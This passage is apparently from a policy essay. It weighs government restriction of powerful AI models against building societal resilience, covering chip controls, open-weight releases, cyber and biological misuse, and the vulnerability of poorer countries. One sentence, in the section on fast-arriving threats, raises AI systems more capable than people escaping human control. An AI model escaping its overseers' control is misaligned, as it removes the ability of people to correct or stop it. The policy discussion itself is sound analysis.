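If society is badly prepared, governments could restrict access to powerful models. The journalist Derek Thompson favours strong action of this kind, according to a reply Kapoor and Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson agrees with them that AI has so far affected jobs and growth much as an ordinary technology would. But he thinks its risks are abnormal, because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not know about. In his view, this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

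Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal political process. They want stronger justification for measures that have more of these features. They are open to some restrictions. They regard controls on chip exports as modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

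Their main objection is that restriction depends on a single chokepoint, the small number of organisations that can build a dangerous model. One discovery that made training much cheaper could remove it, and a society that had relied on restriction and neglected its other defences would then suffer more. To maintain the chokepoint, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Resilience spreads the defences across many organisations, so one failure does not undo them all.

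Kapoor and Narayanan also cite past US restrictions on exporting encryption software as a warning. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but it later gave up most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In their comparison with nuclear weapons, they note that containment has taken decades of diplomacy and even military force, but accept that it was at least somewhat enforceable because uranium is hard to get.

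Toner distinguishes between two aims of controls on chips. Controls can limit who builds the most powerful models, because training one may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, but they cannot stop somebody with eight chips in a basement from running a model that has already been published. They can therefore delay the first dangerous model, or limit how many companies have one, much better than they can contain an ability that has already spread.

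Uren thinks that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and wrote in June that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. By November the weights of a comparable model were public, though it might not run on an ordinary desktop. Delaying criminals' access may still be worthwhile, even if they eventually get these models. During the months when few people could use Mythos Preview, its partners fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox alone.

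Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weakest where they explain why resilience has received so little attention. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. Restriction is tempting because a president can order it alone. If a government cannot carry out the better policy, a delay of several months may be the most it can offer, and organisations that can prepare without its help should use the time.

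### Threats that arrive faster than institutions act

Resilience can fail if new dangers arrive faster than people can respond to them. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every six months, each becomes widely available six months later, and a health service needs two years to adapt to each one. At any time, the service will be adapting to four abilities, three of which criminals will already have. If it has enough staff to work on only two at once, it will fall further behind every year.

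October 2026 may have been a small example. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that people began calling it "Black October" after a wave of serious software flaws became public. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain, and reads this as a sign that the system was working. That seems fair for one bad month, but the same specialists have to deal with the next wave, and training more takes years.

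Toner accepts that the buffer may sometimes be too short. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also does not like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

Defences that work against many threats are the best answer to this problem. A health service can buy backup generators or practise working on paper without knowing which model criminals will use. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, better detection of outbreaks, and drugs that work against many viruses. People can start on all of these now, and one such defence may cover three of the health service's four problems.

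Restricting a model is faster than preparing society for it. The US government's June order shut off two of Anthropic's hosted models almost at once, and no order could have improved the security of every hospital that quickly. With open weights, though, governments have to decide whether to restrict a model before its release, when they know least about the danger.

Toner also limits her argument to misuse. Societies have long adapted as criminals got better tools, but they have never shared the world with machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would be enough if such machines escaped human control.

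### Poorer countries

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country can download them on the same day, so the buffer is about equally long everywhere. But a country with few engineers and little money can do less with it. For this reason, Gandhi and colleagues include income, extreme poverty and tax revenue among their suggested measures of vulnerability. They have tried the framework only on Australia, and even there up-to-date data was hard to find. Nobody can yet use it to say how exposed Malawi or Bolivia is.

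Some defences are cheap to distribute. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, users in poor countries can install the same update as everyone else, if their devices are new enough to run it. But a stockpile of medicines, a laboratory network or an emergency service that has practised for years can't be distributed this way. A country with few electrical engineers might also take much longer to restore power after an attack on its grid.

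Poverty can occasionally reduce exposure to cyberattacks. A clinic that keeps its records on paper cannot lose them to hackers. This protection will shrink as poorer countries move their banking, records and public services online, possibly before they have the staff to secure them. Being offline also doesn't protect a country from infectious disease, and an outbreak that spreads unnoticed in one country can reach all the others. Rich countries therefore have a reason of self-interest to pay for disease surveillance elsewhere.

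Restricting access would not necessarily protect poorer countries. The first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and a small country's health ministry is unlikely to be among the first admitted to such a programme. A ministry that does get access to an American model may lose it suddenly, since the June order targeted foreign nationals.

Open-weight models avoid both problems and are often cheaper. On tasks both models could solve reliably, AISI estimated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. A ministry could check its own software at that price, but a criminal could attack it for the same price, and the ministry would still need somebody to install the fixes.

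A release that the United States could withstand might therefore do serious damage elsewhere. A developer or government that judges a release only by its own country's defences would miss this danger. Either could reduce it by helping poorer countries prepare before the weights come out, for instance by paying for security staff and backup equipment.
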